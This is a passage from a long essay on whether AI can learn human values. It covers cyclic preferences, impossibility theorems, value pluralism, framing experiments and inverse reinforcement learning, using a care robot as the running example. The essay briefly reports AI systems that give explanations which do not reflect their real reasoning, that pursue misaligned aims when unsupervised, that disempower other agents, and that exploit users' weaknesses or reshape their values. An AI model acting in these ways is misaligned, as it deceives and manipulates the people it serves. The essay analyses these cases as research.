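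Now suppose the daughter prefers whichever arrangement does better on most of these three criteria. C beats B on safety and independence. B beats A on safety and closeness to neighbours. A beats C on independence and closeness to neighbours. She prefers C to B, B to A, and A to C, so whichever arrangement she picks, she prefers another. If she acted on each preference in turn, she would pay for one move after another and end up where she started. A utility function that represented her preferences would need u(C) > u(B) > u(A) > u(C), which would make u(C) larger than itself. The same cycle would appear if three relatives each ranked the arrangements by a different one of these criteria and took a majority vote on every pair.

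There is nothing wrong with any of the three rankings. The circle comes from the daughter's method of combining them, which counts how many criteria favour an arrangement and ignores by how much. Scores and weights put this information back. Here are some invented scores out of 10, with the totals under three sets of weights:

| | Safety | Independence | Neighbours | Total, equal weights | Total, independence doubled | Total, safety tripled |
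|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home alone | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 | **26** | 21 |
| B: live-in carer | 7 | 3 | 8 | **18** | 21 | 32 |
| C: care-home flat | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 20 | **33** |

The ranking is no longer circular, because each arrangement now has a single total and totals can be put in order. Any weights, however foolish, would give a consistent ranking, so consistency is no evidence that the weights are right. Each of the three sets of weights in the table ranks a different home first.

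The father might have a settled view about how much risk he would accept to stay near his neighbours, which could justify choosing one set of weights over another. If he answers questions about it consistently, the weights describe something true about him, and the commenter's reply to Armstrong holds. If he has no such view, the weights are somebody's decision about how he should live. The scores need justifying too, because nothing in the original rankings shows that going from 2 to 7 on safety is as large a step as going from 3 to 8 on independence.

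Learning methods can also hide circular preferences. Suppose a rater compares the three homes by counting criteria and always makes the same circular choices. If she compares each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into rewards, fits her choices best when all three homes have the same reward. It then predicts that she has a 50% chance of choosing either home in any pair. An engineer who saw only the rewards would wrongly conclude that she was indifferent.

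### Principles that no ordering can satisfy

Giving up the daughter's method of counting criteria costs her very little. But some moral principles that seem hard to give up also lead to a circle. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes his examples from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. One of them, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles. With invented numbers, it goes as follows:

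1. Imagine 1,000 people who all have excellent lives. Make each of them slightly better off and add a huge crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse than before, since the original people have gained and the newcomers' lives are still worth living.
2. Now give everybody the same level of welfare, just above what the crowd had. If the crowd is large enough, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
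3. Raise everybody's welfare a little, so that their lives are still only just worth living. This is better, because every person has gained.
4. Yet 1,000 people with excellent lives are at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the enormous population at the end is better than the 1,000 people at the beginning, but the fourth implies that it is not. No complete and transitive ordering of outcomes can therefore satisfy all four principles. Unlike the conflict between the daughter's wishes, this is a contradiction, and a practical fix like spiked shoes can't resolve it.

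Eckersley argues that an AI can't avoid the problem by learning from human judgements instead of being given a written objective. If the system's output is a utility function, it is a complete and transitive ordering however the system arrived at it, so it must violate at least one of the principles. He adds that the human supervisors' choices will show the same tension, because the supervisors share the intuitions behind the principles.

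The mathematical part of this argument is sound, but Eckersley offers no experiment to test whether supervisors' choices are really circular in this way. Some supervisors might drop a principle when they see where it leads, as some philosophers do. He thinks it would be irresponsible for a developer to build in a choice about which principle to drop while people disagree so widely about it, but a learned objective would also end up containing one.

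It is also less clear how far his conclusion extends beyond population ethics. Eckersley expects similar trouble whenever a system pursues several goods at once, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and he notes that researchers have already proved impossibility results about fairness. But two competing goods are not enough to produce an impossibility theorem. "A safer arrangement is better, other things being equal" and "a freer arrangement is better, other things being equal" are compatible, and every set of positive weights in the table satisfies both. An impossibility theorem requires principles strong enough to settle how the goods trade off, like the four principles about populations. A care robot comparing three homes for one man will probably never face such a set of principles, but an AI that helps to plan a country's health spending might.

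Eckersley's own remedy is to stop giving high-stakes systems an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. A system could instead use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in any circle must then stay undecided. With the father's three homes, for example, the robot can't leave only A and C unranked. If it keeps "C is better than B" and "B is better than A", then C is better than A by transitivity, which contradicts the preference for A over C.

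Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to several complete orderings. Eckersley proves that in a circle of n principles, at least one then has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. This is because every complete ordering violates at least one principle in the circle, so the n probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n. In the example of the three homes, the robot would have to accept at least a one-in-three chance of violating at least one particular preference of the daughter's.

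Neither remedy determines what the system should do. It could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. On the icy morning, waiting means the father stays in. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with objectives that are certain and open-ended would nearly always try to disempower other agents, while those with uncertain objectives would do so only under threat. If he is right, uncertainty matters far more than any problem about populations.

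### Values without a common scale

Weighting safety against independence requires a common scale on which to measure both. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that values generally share such a scale. He called his view pluralism and contrasted it with the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that we can reliably find it, and that all the true answers fit together. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he recalled how reading Machiavelli had shaken his faith in that belief. Machiavelli thought that the virtues of ancient Rome, such as boldness in the pursuit of power, would not survive alongside Christian humility, and he gave no higher standard for choosing between them.

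Berlin held that such clashes also occur within a single person and do not show that one of the values is false. Someone can hold both strict justice and mercy as ultimate values and still have to choose between them. Berlin's line "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs" describes another such conflict, between the liberty of the strong and the safety of the weak.

He also claimed that values can be incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have meant that there is no common measure for comparing their importance in the abstract and no fixed rule of priority between them. Philosophers still dispute whether his idea was coherent. Either way, it differs from the claim that values conflict, because things with a common measure can also conflict, as rent and food do in a tight budget even though money measures both.

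Berlin's position also seems to clash with Marcus's test. He thought that a perfect world in which all good things coexist is incoherent as well as unattainable, because if liberty and equality never clashed there, the words would not mean what we mean by them. Bernard Williams claims more cautiously in *Conflicts of values* that we cannot conceive of a world that has eliminated all conflict between values without losing something of value. If Berlin is right, there may be no possible world in which the father is both perfectly safe and perfectly free, since part of freedom is being able to take real risks. But this depends on reading each value as a demand for the maximum. The daughter did not ask for perfect safety and perfect freedom, and a robot can give her father a good deal of each.

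Berlin warned against dramatising the incompatibility of values. He thought that people could balance claims and reach compromises in concrete situations, starting with a duty to avoid extremes of suffering. His pluralism therefore allows for choices between values that aren't arbitrary, though it does imply that weights fixed in advance for every case will be wrong in some of them.

### The small-improvement argument

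Berlin relied mostly on history and on what it feels like to choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang offers something closer to a proof that some pairs of options do not fit on a single scale. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, begins with hard comparisons, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, or whether to become an accountant or a skydiver. Her small-improvement argument can be put in terms of the father's home and the flat:

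1. His home is not better overall than the flat, and the flat is not better overall than his home.
2. His home with a slightly warmer kitchen would be better than his home as it is.
3. But his home with the warmer kitchen would still not be better than the flat.
4. If two things are exactly equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.

Suppose the home and the flat were equally good. Then by the second and fourth premises, the home with the warmer kitchen would be better than the flat, which contradicts the third premise. So the original home and the flat are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better. None of the three usual relations holds between them. Two ten-pound notes are different, because adding a penny to one would settle the choice.

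Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang argues instead that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par", and that people can still compare them and choose rationally. Her second argument, the chaining argument, starts with an imaginary squalid care home that is plainly worse than the father's house. She improves it in many small steps, each changing only one feature, until it is as good as the real flat. She holds that one such small change cannot make two comparable things incomparable. If the squalid home is comparable with his house, then so is the flat.

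The chaining argument has met two objections. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that the principle about small changes assumes what Chang needs to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, thinks the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". As with baldness, small steps might take us from comparable to incomparable without any single step seeming to make the difference.

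The small-improvement argument itself has a simpler weakness in its first and third premises. The daughter can't tell which home is better, even with a warmer kitchen, but that doesn't mean she knows that neither is better. The flat may be slightly better without her knowing it, in which case the premises reflect her ignorance. Or "better" may be vague when the options differ in so many ways, making this pair a borderline case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, holds that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. In a later essay, Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately.

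She answers that people can settle a borderline case of a vague word by decision, but not a comparison like the family's. Once people agree to call a man with 2,000 hairs "bald", they have nothing left to find out about whether he is bald. But even if the family agrees to call the father's home "better", they can still ask which home is better for him, so she concludes that the difficulty was never only about a word. Critics reply that one of the usual three relations may still hold without our knowing which. She thinks this reply begs the question.

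Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, go further than the other critics. They argue that every comparative in ordinary language obeys a principle that rules out such gaps. If two things can each be compared with themselves in height, creativity or goodness, then one is at least as tall, as creative or as good as the other. They think many supposed counterexamples come from not being careful enough about vagueness. If they are right, the orderings are complete, but that would not help a robot much, since nobody might be able to discover them.

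The dispute remains open. The small-improvement argument does not seem strong enough to prove that human values lack a common scale, but it does supply a useful test. If the daughter says that she can't choose between the home and the flat, the robot could ask whether a warmer kitchen would decide it. If it would, she was more or less indifferent. If it would not, she is torn or unsure, and giving the two options equal scores would misrepresent her. Eckersley notes that systems that let people express such hesitation usually treat it as a sign that the options are nearly equal or as no information. Neither treatment fits someone who knows the options well and is torn between them.

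### Whether pluralism defeats fixed targets

The most ambitious use of Berlin in writing on AI comes from Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*. Spizzirri argues that no fixed statement of human values, whether a reward function or a written constitution, is enough to keep an AI aligned as it becomes more capable and more independent. He relies on three premises:

- Facts about what people choose never establish what they ought to choose.
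- Human values are plural and often incommensurable.
- A powerful AI will change the world until the terms in its specification no longer fit.

He illustrates the last premise with a system trained to be "transparent", meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" now has two readings that the trainers had no reason to distinguish.

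Spizzirri argues from pluralism that a utility function puts all outcomes in one order, and that if Berlin is right, no such order exists. He considers the obvious fix, which is to keep several objectives separate and reject an option only if another beats it on one objective and is at least as good on the rest. This rules out none of the father's three homes, because each is best at something, and the family must still pick one. Spizzirri says the system can then use hidden weights, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person every time. He thinks written principles are no better, because "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it.

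He also argues that the repairs undermine one another. Collecting more data about people's choices helps only if the data reflect stable values, and keeping several objectives separate helps only if their meaning stays fixed. He thinks pluralism rules out the first condition and a changing world rules out the second. He concedes that this does not prove that every fixed specification must fail, and he accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision.

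Spizzirri is right that keeping objectives separate postpones the choice between them, but his case relies too heavily on Berlin. At one point he writes that Berlin's critique shows that human values do not take the form of a utility function, although elsewhere he makes this conditional on Berlin's being correct. As the argument over parity shows, philosophers are far from agreeing on whether Berlin is correct. A single choice also doesn't reveal a fixed rate for trading one value against another. If the robot lets the father walk this morning, its choice is consistent with many different weightings of the values involved, and with having no weighting at all. Spizzirri also cites a 2025 finding that leading AI models, when free to act on their own, pursued misaligned aims far more often than supervised tests had suggested. That is evidence that good behaviour in tests may not last, but it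 doesn't show that incommensurable values were the cause.

A human carer given the same instruction would also have to choose on the icy morning without a common scale, yet families trust some carers to choose well. If having to choose between incommensurable values made good conduct impossible, people couldn't act well either. Spizzirri answers that the fault lies in closure, his term for the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the situations it governs. A frozen reward function can't be revised the way a good carer can revise her idea of what safety is for after a month with the father.

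Retraining does not satisfy him, because he thinks it replaces one fixed target with a newer one. He wants a system whose values keep forming through its dealings with people, though he admits nobody knows whether one can be built. If Berlin was right about pluralism, it would be true for such a system too. On the icy morning, the robot would still have to decide whether to hand the father his stick, using the values it had by then.

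## Whether settled values lie behind the statements

Weighing the father's safety against his independence makes sense if he already has a view about how much of one he would give up for the other. When he tells the robot "I'd sooner take my chances than sit indoors", he may be reporting such a view, or he may be forming it as he speaks, influenced by his mood that morning, how the robot asked the question and what he said a minute earlier.

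Some researchers treat statements as more or less accurate reports of values that existed before anyone asked. Others, including the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, hold that people often have no ready answer and construct one on the spot. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the disagreement in 1990 with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One says he calls the pitches as he sees them and another says he calls them as they are, so both assume there is something to report. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that people construct their answers when asked.

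These views predict different patterns of error. If people report existing values carelessly, their answers should scatter around their true values, and a robot could average out the mistakes by asking often enough. If people construct their answers when asked, the answers should shift in a consistent direction whenever the method of asking changes, and averaging would give only the typical response to one method. Someone who believes in existing values can still attribute these shifts to biased methods, but then has to explain how we would find the true values.

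### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment on this question is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined a disease that will probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read how many people each programme would save. The first would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option.

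Another group read about the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths instead. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option. Each student saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

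The psychologist David Mandel proposed that ambiguity explains the effect. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On those readings, the certain option is better in one version than in the other, so the students' preferences needn't have changed. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect, as they report in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada.

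The framing effect has held up well elsewhere too. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the Many Labs project's report by Klein and colleagues, covers 13 psychological effects tested on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including gain and loss framing. The political scientist Brian Gaines tried the disease problem during the COVID pandemic, when it was no longer far-fetched, and did not get the original result. Other attempts from the same period did get it. One of them, by Otterbring and colleagues (2021), found the effect for both real and hypothetical diseases, according to the entry on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. So the effect is real, though researchers can't yet say exactly when it appears.

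A care robot constantly has to choose between such wordings. It could tell the daughter that her father gets home unhurt from 299 walks in 300, or that one walk in 300 ends in a serious fall. If her answer depends on which sentence she hears, the robot can't treat either answer as her view of the risk. But the disease problem involves an unfamiliar decision about strangers, and people might have firmer views on matters closer to home.

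### Bids, journalists and an altered questionnaire

Small gambles for money are more familiar, and people are inconsistent about those as well. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic used pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

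Both bets are worth just under $4 on average. The experimenters asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite pattern was rare, so the students weren't just answering carelessly. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet, and on the amount they could win when they price it.

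Lichtenstein and Slovic found the pattern again among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The pattern threatened the theory that people choose by consulting stable preferences, so the economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments to make it disappear. They reported in 1979 that it persisted even with real payments.

People's political opinions can depend on the order of the questions they are asked. Armstrong, who calls values "underdefined" when answers depend on wording, discusses an American survey from the early Cold War. When respondents were first asked whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, 36 percent agreed, but 73 percent agreed when that question followed one about American reporters in the Soviet Union. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the questions in 1980 and found a narrower gap, with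 55 and 75 percent agreeing. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer gave these people's real values. He also warns that an AI tasked with maximising people's values could use such effects to make them value whatever is easiest to supply.

The respondents may still have had values. In 1983, Schuman and Jacob Ludwig attributed the effect to a norm of even-handedness, under which people who had just claimed a freedom for their own side's reporters felt bound to grant it to the other side's. A person could hold that norm firmly and distrust communists just as firmly without ever having decided which should take priority. In that case, they had both values before the interview and constructed only their answer during it.

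In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) changed people's answers after they had given them. Their 160 participants marked how far they agreed with 12 moral statements on a sheet attached to a clipboard. When the participants turned the page, a slip with two of the statements stuck to glue on the back of the clipboard and peeled away, exposing their opposites underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email ought to be forbidden now saw the same mark beside a statement that it ought to be permitted. The experimenters then asked the participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. 69 percent missed at least one of the two changes, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first marked.

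The result is startling, but we should be careful what we infer from it. Participants may have trusted a sheet in their own handwriting over their memory, or not wanted to look foolish in front of a researcher, and almost a third caught both changes. The experiment is better evidence about reasons than about values, because it shows that people can sincerely explain a judgement they never made. An engineer might ask the rater who preferred following the father to keeping him indoors why she chose that, hoping to recover what the comparison leaves out. She might then give a reason that played no part in her choice.

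Developers can also use this flexibility deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions such as rewording the question or coaching people beforehand could bring the preferences people express closer to the formula a training method assumes. The researchers treat a person's underlying reward function as fixed and try to change only how the person expresses it. But if people construct preferences when asked, changing how they express a preference is hard to separate from changing the preference itself, and coaching a rater comes close to telling her what to prefer.

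### What stays the same

Plott, who had helped confirm the reversals, later came to think that much of the evidence for constructed preferences came from people who were new to the task. His discovered preference hypothesis of 1996 holds that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, and that practice, feedback and real stakes then bring their choices into line with attitudes they had all along. An experiment by James Cox and Grether from the same year supports the hypothesis. People priced bets in an auction, and after five rounds their prices generally agreed with their choices.

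However, people might end up consistent because they picked up a price from the auction. In 2003 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported that bidders tend to move towards the prices they saw in earlier rounds, which shouldn't happen if the auction merely revealed their preferences. Some decisions also can't be practised. The father could find out how he likes a flat in a care home by living there for six months, but by then his house may be gone and his tastes may have adapted to the flat.

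If Plott is right about somebody, an observer can still learn only so much from watching them learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees a person's actions but not the rewards the person gets from them. They measure the person's mistakes by regret, the total reward missed through not taking the best action from the start:

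regret after T rounds = T × (reward of the best action) − (total reward received)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average mistake shrinks towards zero, and the observer can simply assume that whatever the person did last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on that assumption has regret at most 1 greater than the person's. But no method is guaranteed to recover how large the rewards are. For any method, there is some learner for whom its total error grows in proportion to T. If the father tries the bus, a delivery service and walking, and settles on walking, the robot learns that walking suits him best. It doesn't learn by how much, so it can't predict how much ice it would take to change his mind.

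Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a different kind of learner. His estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, and he chooses actions with higher estimated rewards more often, according to a fixed formula. The differences between the rewards can then be inferred from how often he chooses each action. Both results assume that the person has a fixed reward function to discover, and Plott and his critics disagree about whether people do.

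Surveys of broad values give more direct evidence of stability. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten values, including security, self-direction, tradition and benevolence, and has people rate each as a guiding principle in their lives. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54. The average rankings were very similar. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked highest almost everywhere, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. Individuals' values are also fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and reported in 2016 that people largely kept their positions relative to one another on each value.

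Such results are hard to explain if people invent their values afresh at every interview. But the results concern very general words. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides, and self-direction is opposite security. The daughter's "keep him safe, and let him live the way he wants" expresses both values. She and her father may each keep the same ranking of the two for the rest of their lives without having any view about a 1 in 300 chance of a fall.

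People seem to construct specific verdicts from fairly stable general concerns, though how much they construct depends on the case. A man who has refused to go out in the dark for ten years is probably reporting a settled preference when he refuses tonight. When he says how attached to a robot he would like to become, he is probably working out his preference as he answers.

### Whether values are there to be found

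Alexey Turchin, who co-wrote the early survey of theories of value in AI safety, doubts that value learning has anything to find. He argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of people, not objects inside them. If a programmer gives an agent a utility function, the function is in the code whether or not anyone looks for it. A person's values depend more on how they are described, much as a mountain with several summits can be mapped as one mountain or three. No region of the brain stores values separately from memories, habits and emotions, and what people say, choose and feel may indicate different values. An AI would therefore need a theory of what values are before it could extract any, and psychology offers many theories that each fit the data in their own way.

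Turchin adds that declared values predict behaviour poorly. In an experiment that John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973, students at a theological seminary passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. About 10 percent of those in a hurry stopped to help, compared with 63 percent of those with time to spare. Turchin also cites an estimate that the correlation between a person's traits or past conduct and their behaviour in a new situation is no more than about 0.3.

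The seminary result is weaker support than it looks. The study had only 40 students, and the 10 percent of hurried students who helped was a single person. Darley and Batson themselves thought the hurried students were torn between stopping to help and reaching the person waiting for them. If so, the students had two values and could act on only one.

A correlation of 0.3 is also compatible with a good deal of stability. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at r, then the averages of two sets of n occasions correlate at

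n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With r = 0.3 and n = 20, this comes to about 0.9. The robot may predict any one morning badly and still predict a month fairly well, if the mornings are reasonably alike. Seymour Epstein found this pattern in 1979, when he compared people's behaviour on single days with averages over many days. It supports the view that people have lasting dispositions, but it doesn't show that those dispositions are values. The decision about the ice also has to be made on a single morning, when the robot's prediction may be poor.

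A more general reply to Turchin is that a description can be accurate enough to act on even if the thing described has no sharp edges. The ground is equally high whether a map shows one mountain or three. Turchin grants that descriptions of values aren't arbitrary, and that people's answers about their preferences can be statistically consistent. Nearly everyone, nearly all the time, wants not to be injured, not to be hated by everyone they know, and not to have someone they love die. An AI could learn these preferences without any theory of where the brain stores them, and one that reliably acted on them would avoid most of the disasters people worry about.

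That reply is right about the clear cases, and it weakens Turchin's conclusion that researchers should look more to AI safety methods that don't rely on human values. It helps less when different descriptions fit a person equally well but imply opposite actions. For example, one description of the father might mention his pride and another his forgetfulness. Both may predict the same behaviour, but they would justify different care.

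### The father who refuses his walking frame

This difficulty has a precise form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what an AI can infer about people's rewards from their behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. They split a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is whatever turns the rewards into actions, including all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is the policy, π:

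p(R) = π

The AI can observe only π, and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose the father's doctor has given him a walking frame, and every morning he leaves it in the hall. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Reward for taking the frame | Reward for leaving it | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He values independence and acts on it | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward | Leaves it |
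| He values safety and acts from habit | 1 | 0 | Does what he has always done | Leaves it |
| He values safety and acts against what he values | 1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Leaves it |

If he values independence, the robot should leave the frame where it is. If he acts from habit, it should put the frame beside his chair, where he will see it. If he systematically acts against what he values, his refusals are the best evidence that he wants the frame, and perhaps the robot should insist that he take it, no matter how strongly he objects.

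More observation doesn't necessarily help. If he takes the frame once in a year, on a day when his grandson is visiting, perhaps he valued the boy's peace of mind above his own pride, or perhaps the boy handed it to him and broke the habit. Even the perverse account still fits if we add that he stops acting against his values in front of children. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and prove that any reward function is still compatible with that behaviour, π. Their one-line proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless.

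An AI in this position can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. A result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, implies that whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward function will be at least half the worst loss any behaviour could have caused. In the simplest case, a robot either brings the frame or leaves it. If it tosses a coin, it will be wrong half the time whichever the father wants, and any other rule will be wrong more often under one of his two possible preferences.

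Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming a planner. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, every such method has to assume some relation between behaviour and reward. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, with some random error. The Bradley-Terry model is based on this assumption about raters. The assumption works for slips, which go in all directions, but not for a habit, which goes the same way every time. A robot using it to interpret the father's behaviour would count each of his 300 refusals as evidence that he dislikes the frame.

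Even with a more realistic model of how people plan, their behaviour may carry too little information about their values. Many psychologists think that people discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt for some constant k. Suppose k is 1, resting today is worth 6 to the father, and doing his exercises today would bring him 10 tomorrow. Today he compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and rests. Ten days earlier he would have compared 6/11, about 0.55, with 10/12, about 0.83, and planned to exercise. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such people doesn't in general carry enough information about their rewards to identify what would be best for them.

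An AI that mistakes people's weaknesses for their values can harm them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one video a day for each of 150 users. Whether a user watched to the end depended on how well the video matched their tastes and how well it exploited their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system with information about both got users to finish about 77 percent of its videos, while one that always picked what they would enjoy most managed about 46 percent. But on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first system's users scored about −2.4 and the second's about +3. These numbers depend on how the researchers built the simulation. The researchers also decided in advance which features were tastes and which were weaknesses, a distinction that an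 AI can't infer from behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

The account on which the father always acts against his values seems absurd. Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations that fit the data by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They found that choosing the simplest account doesn't lead to the sensible one.

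Suppose that the shortest program for everything the father would ever do is a million characters long. The following accounts need that program and only a few extra lines:

- He values nothing, and his planner just carries out the program.
- He values doing whatever the program prescribes, and picks the action with the highest reward.
- He values doing anything else, and picks the action with the lowest reward.

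Any account that explains his behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than a million characters. These three empty accounts are about as simple as any such account can be.

Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. Take any sensible pair of planner and reward function, p and R. Define a reversed planner, −p, that does with any rewards what p would do with their negatives. Then

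−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair adds little more than two minus signs to the description. So saying that the father hates independence and is consistently bad at avoiding it is almost as simple as saying that he values independence and pursues it.

The same action can also fit opposite reward functions, even when both explanations are ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and has a strong hand, though Bob is behaving as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may be fond of him, want him to win, and believe from his behavior that he has the better hand. In that hand, her two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Someone who saw how she reached her decision could determine which was hers, but only if they could tell which part of her thinking was about the cards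 and which was about Bob.

These results hold only for a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character long. They also show only that the empty accounts are about as simple as possible, not that the sensible account is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but call this a conjecture. A sensible account has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that centuries of study have produced no simple method for separating what people want from their mistakes.

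A critic replied that the same reasoning would rule out physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and there is always an empty alternative, such as a blank starting state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The critic also pointed out that a sensible account may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If the father's brain contains something like goals and something like habits, the million-character program may already contain them too. The empty accounts would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the sensible one.

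This seems a fair objection to the conjecture. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, and an AI can predict the father perfectly without splitting him into wants and mistakes. The AI needs the split only to decide what to do for him. Armstrong also pointed out that the reply doesn't apply to the reversed pair, which stays almost as simple as the sensible one wherever the sensible one ranks. He appears to be right about the second point, but the difficulty may be smaller than it sounds. An engineer could exclude the fully reversed father by assuming that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite.

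But excluding him still leaves similar cases. One is a father who pursues his own values well in everything except the use of his walking frame, where he acts against them. This is an everyday idea, and it is what his daughter means when she says that he is just being stubborn.

### How far his own words help

To work out what someone wants, people usually ask as well as watch. If the father tells the robot "I keep forgetting the thing", that suggests habit, and if he says "It makes me look ninety", that suggests something closer to pride or independence. Someone who says "If I were more sensible, I'd be exercising instead of watching television" even distinguishes what they want from the mistake they're making. Critics of the theorem have argued that physicists have no such evidence, because planets can't describe their own motion, but that people do provide it and the theorem leaves it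 out.

In the theorem, however, talking is another kind of behaviour. A planner that makes the father say the opposite of what he wants fits his words as easily as a perverse planner fits his actions. To learn anything from what he says, the robot has to assume something like "people mostly tell the truth about what they want, unless they have a reason to hide it". The robot can't establish this assumption by watching him, because any test would require already knowing what he wants.

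Still, almost everyone makes that assumption, and it is useful. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and see "no reason for despair", because a few of them together with plenty of data might be enough. The theorem therefore allows that a machine could learn what people value, but only if somebody supplies a view about what counts as a mistake.

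Gorman and Armstrong compare such assumptions to labels in a dataset. One example is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are about how to settle conflicts within a person, for instance by putting moral values above tastes, or how to extend a preference to a new situation. Gorman and Armstrong think writing them all out by hand would take far too long. Language models may have made this less of an obstacle, because human writing is full of these labels. Novels, advice columns and nursing manuals contain descriptions of what people do and judgements about whether they meant it, regretted it or were fooling themselves. A model trained on such writing has probably absorbed many of the usual assumptions without anyone listing them.

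The judgements it absorbs don't all agree, though. A geriatric nurse and a campaigner for disabled people's rights might interpret the same refusal differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They conclude that an account of somebody's values also contains information about the culture and history of whoever wrote it.

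The father isn't a neutral judge of his own case either. If people can defend answers they never gave, then asking him "Is it habit, or do you really not want it?" may prompt him to give a reason that he adopts from then on. The robot could ask again on another day with different wording, mentioning the falls before the freedom. If he gives the same answer each time, he is probably reporting a view he holds. If his answer changes with the wording, he may have no settled view about the frame, and whoever words the question will partly determine what he wants.

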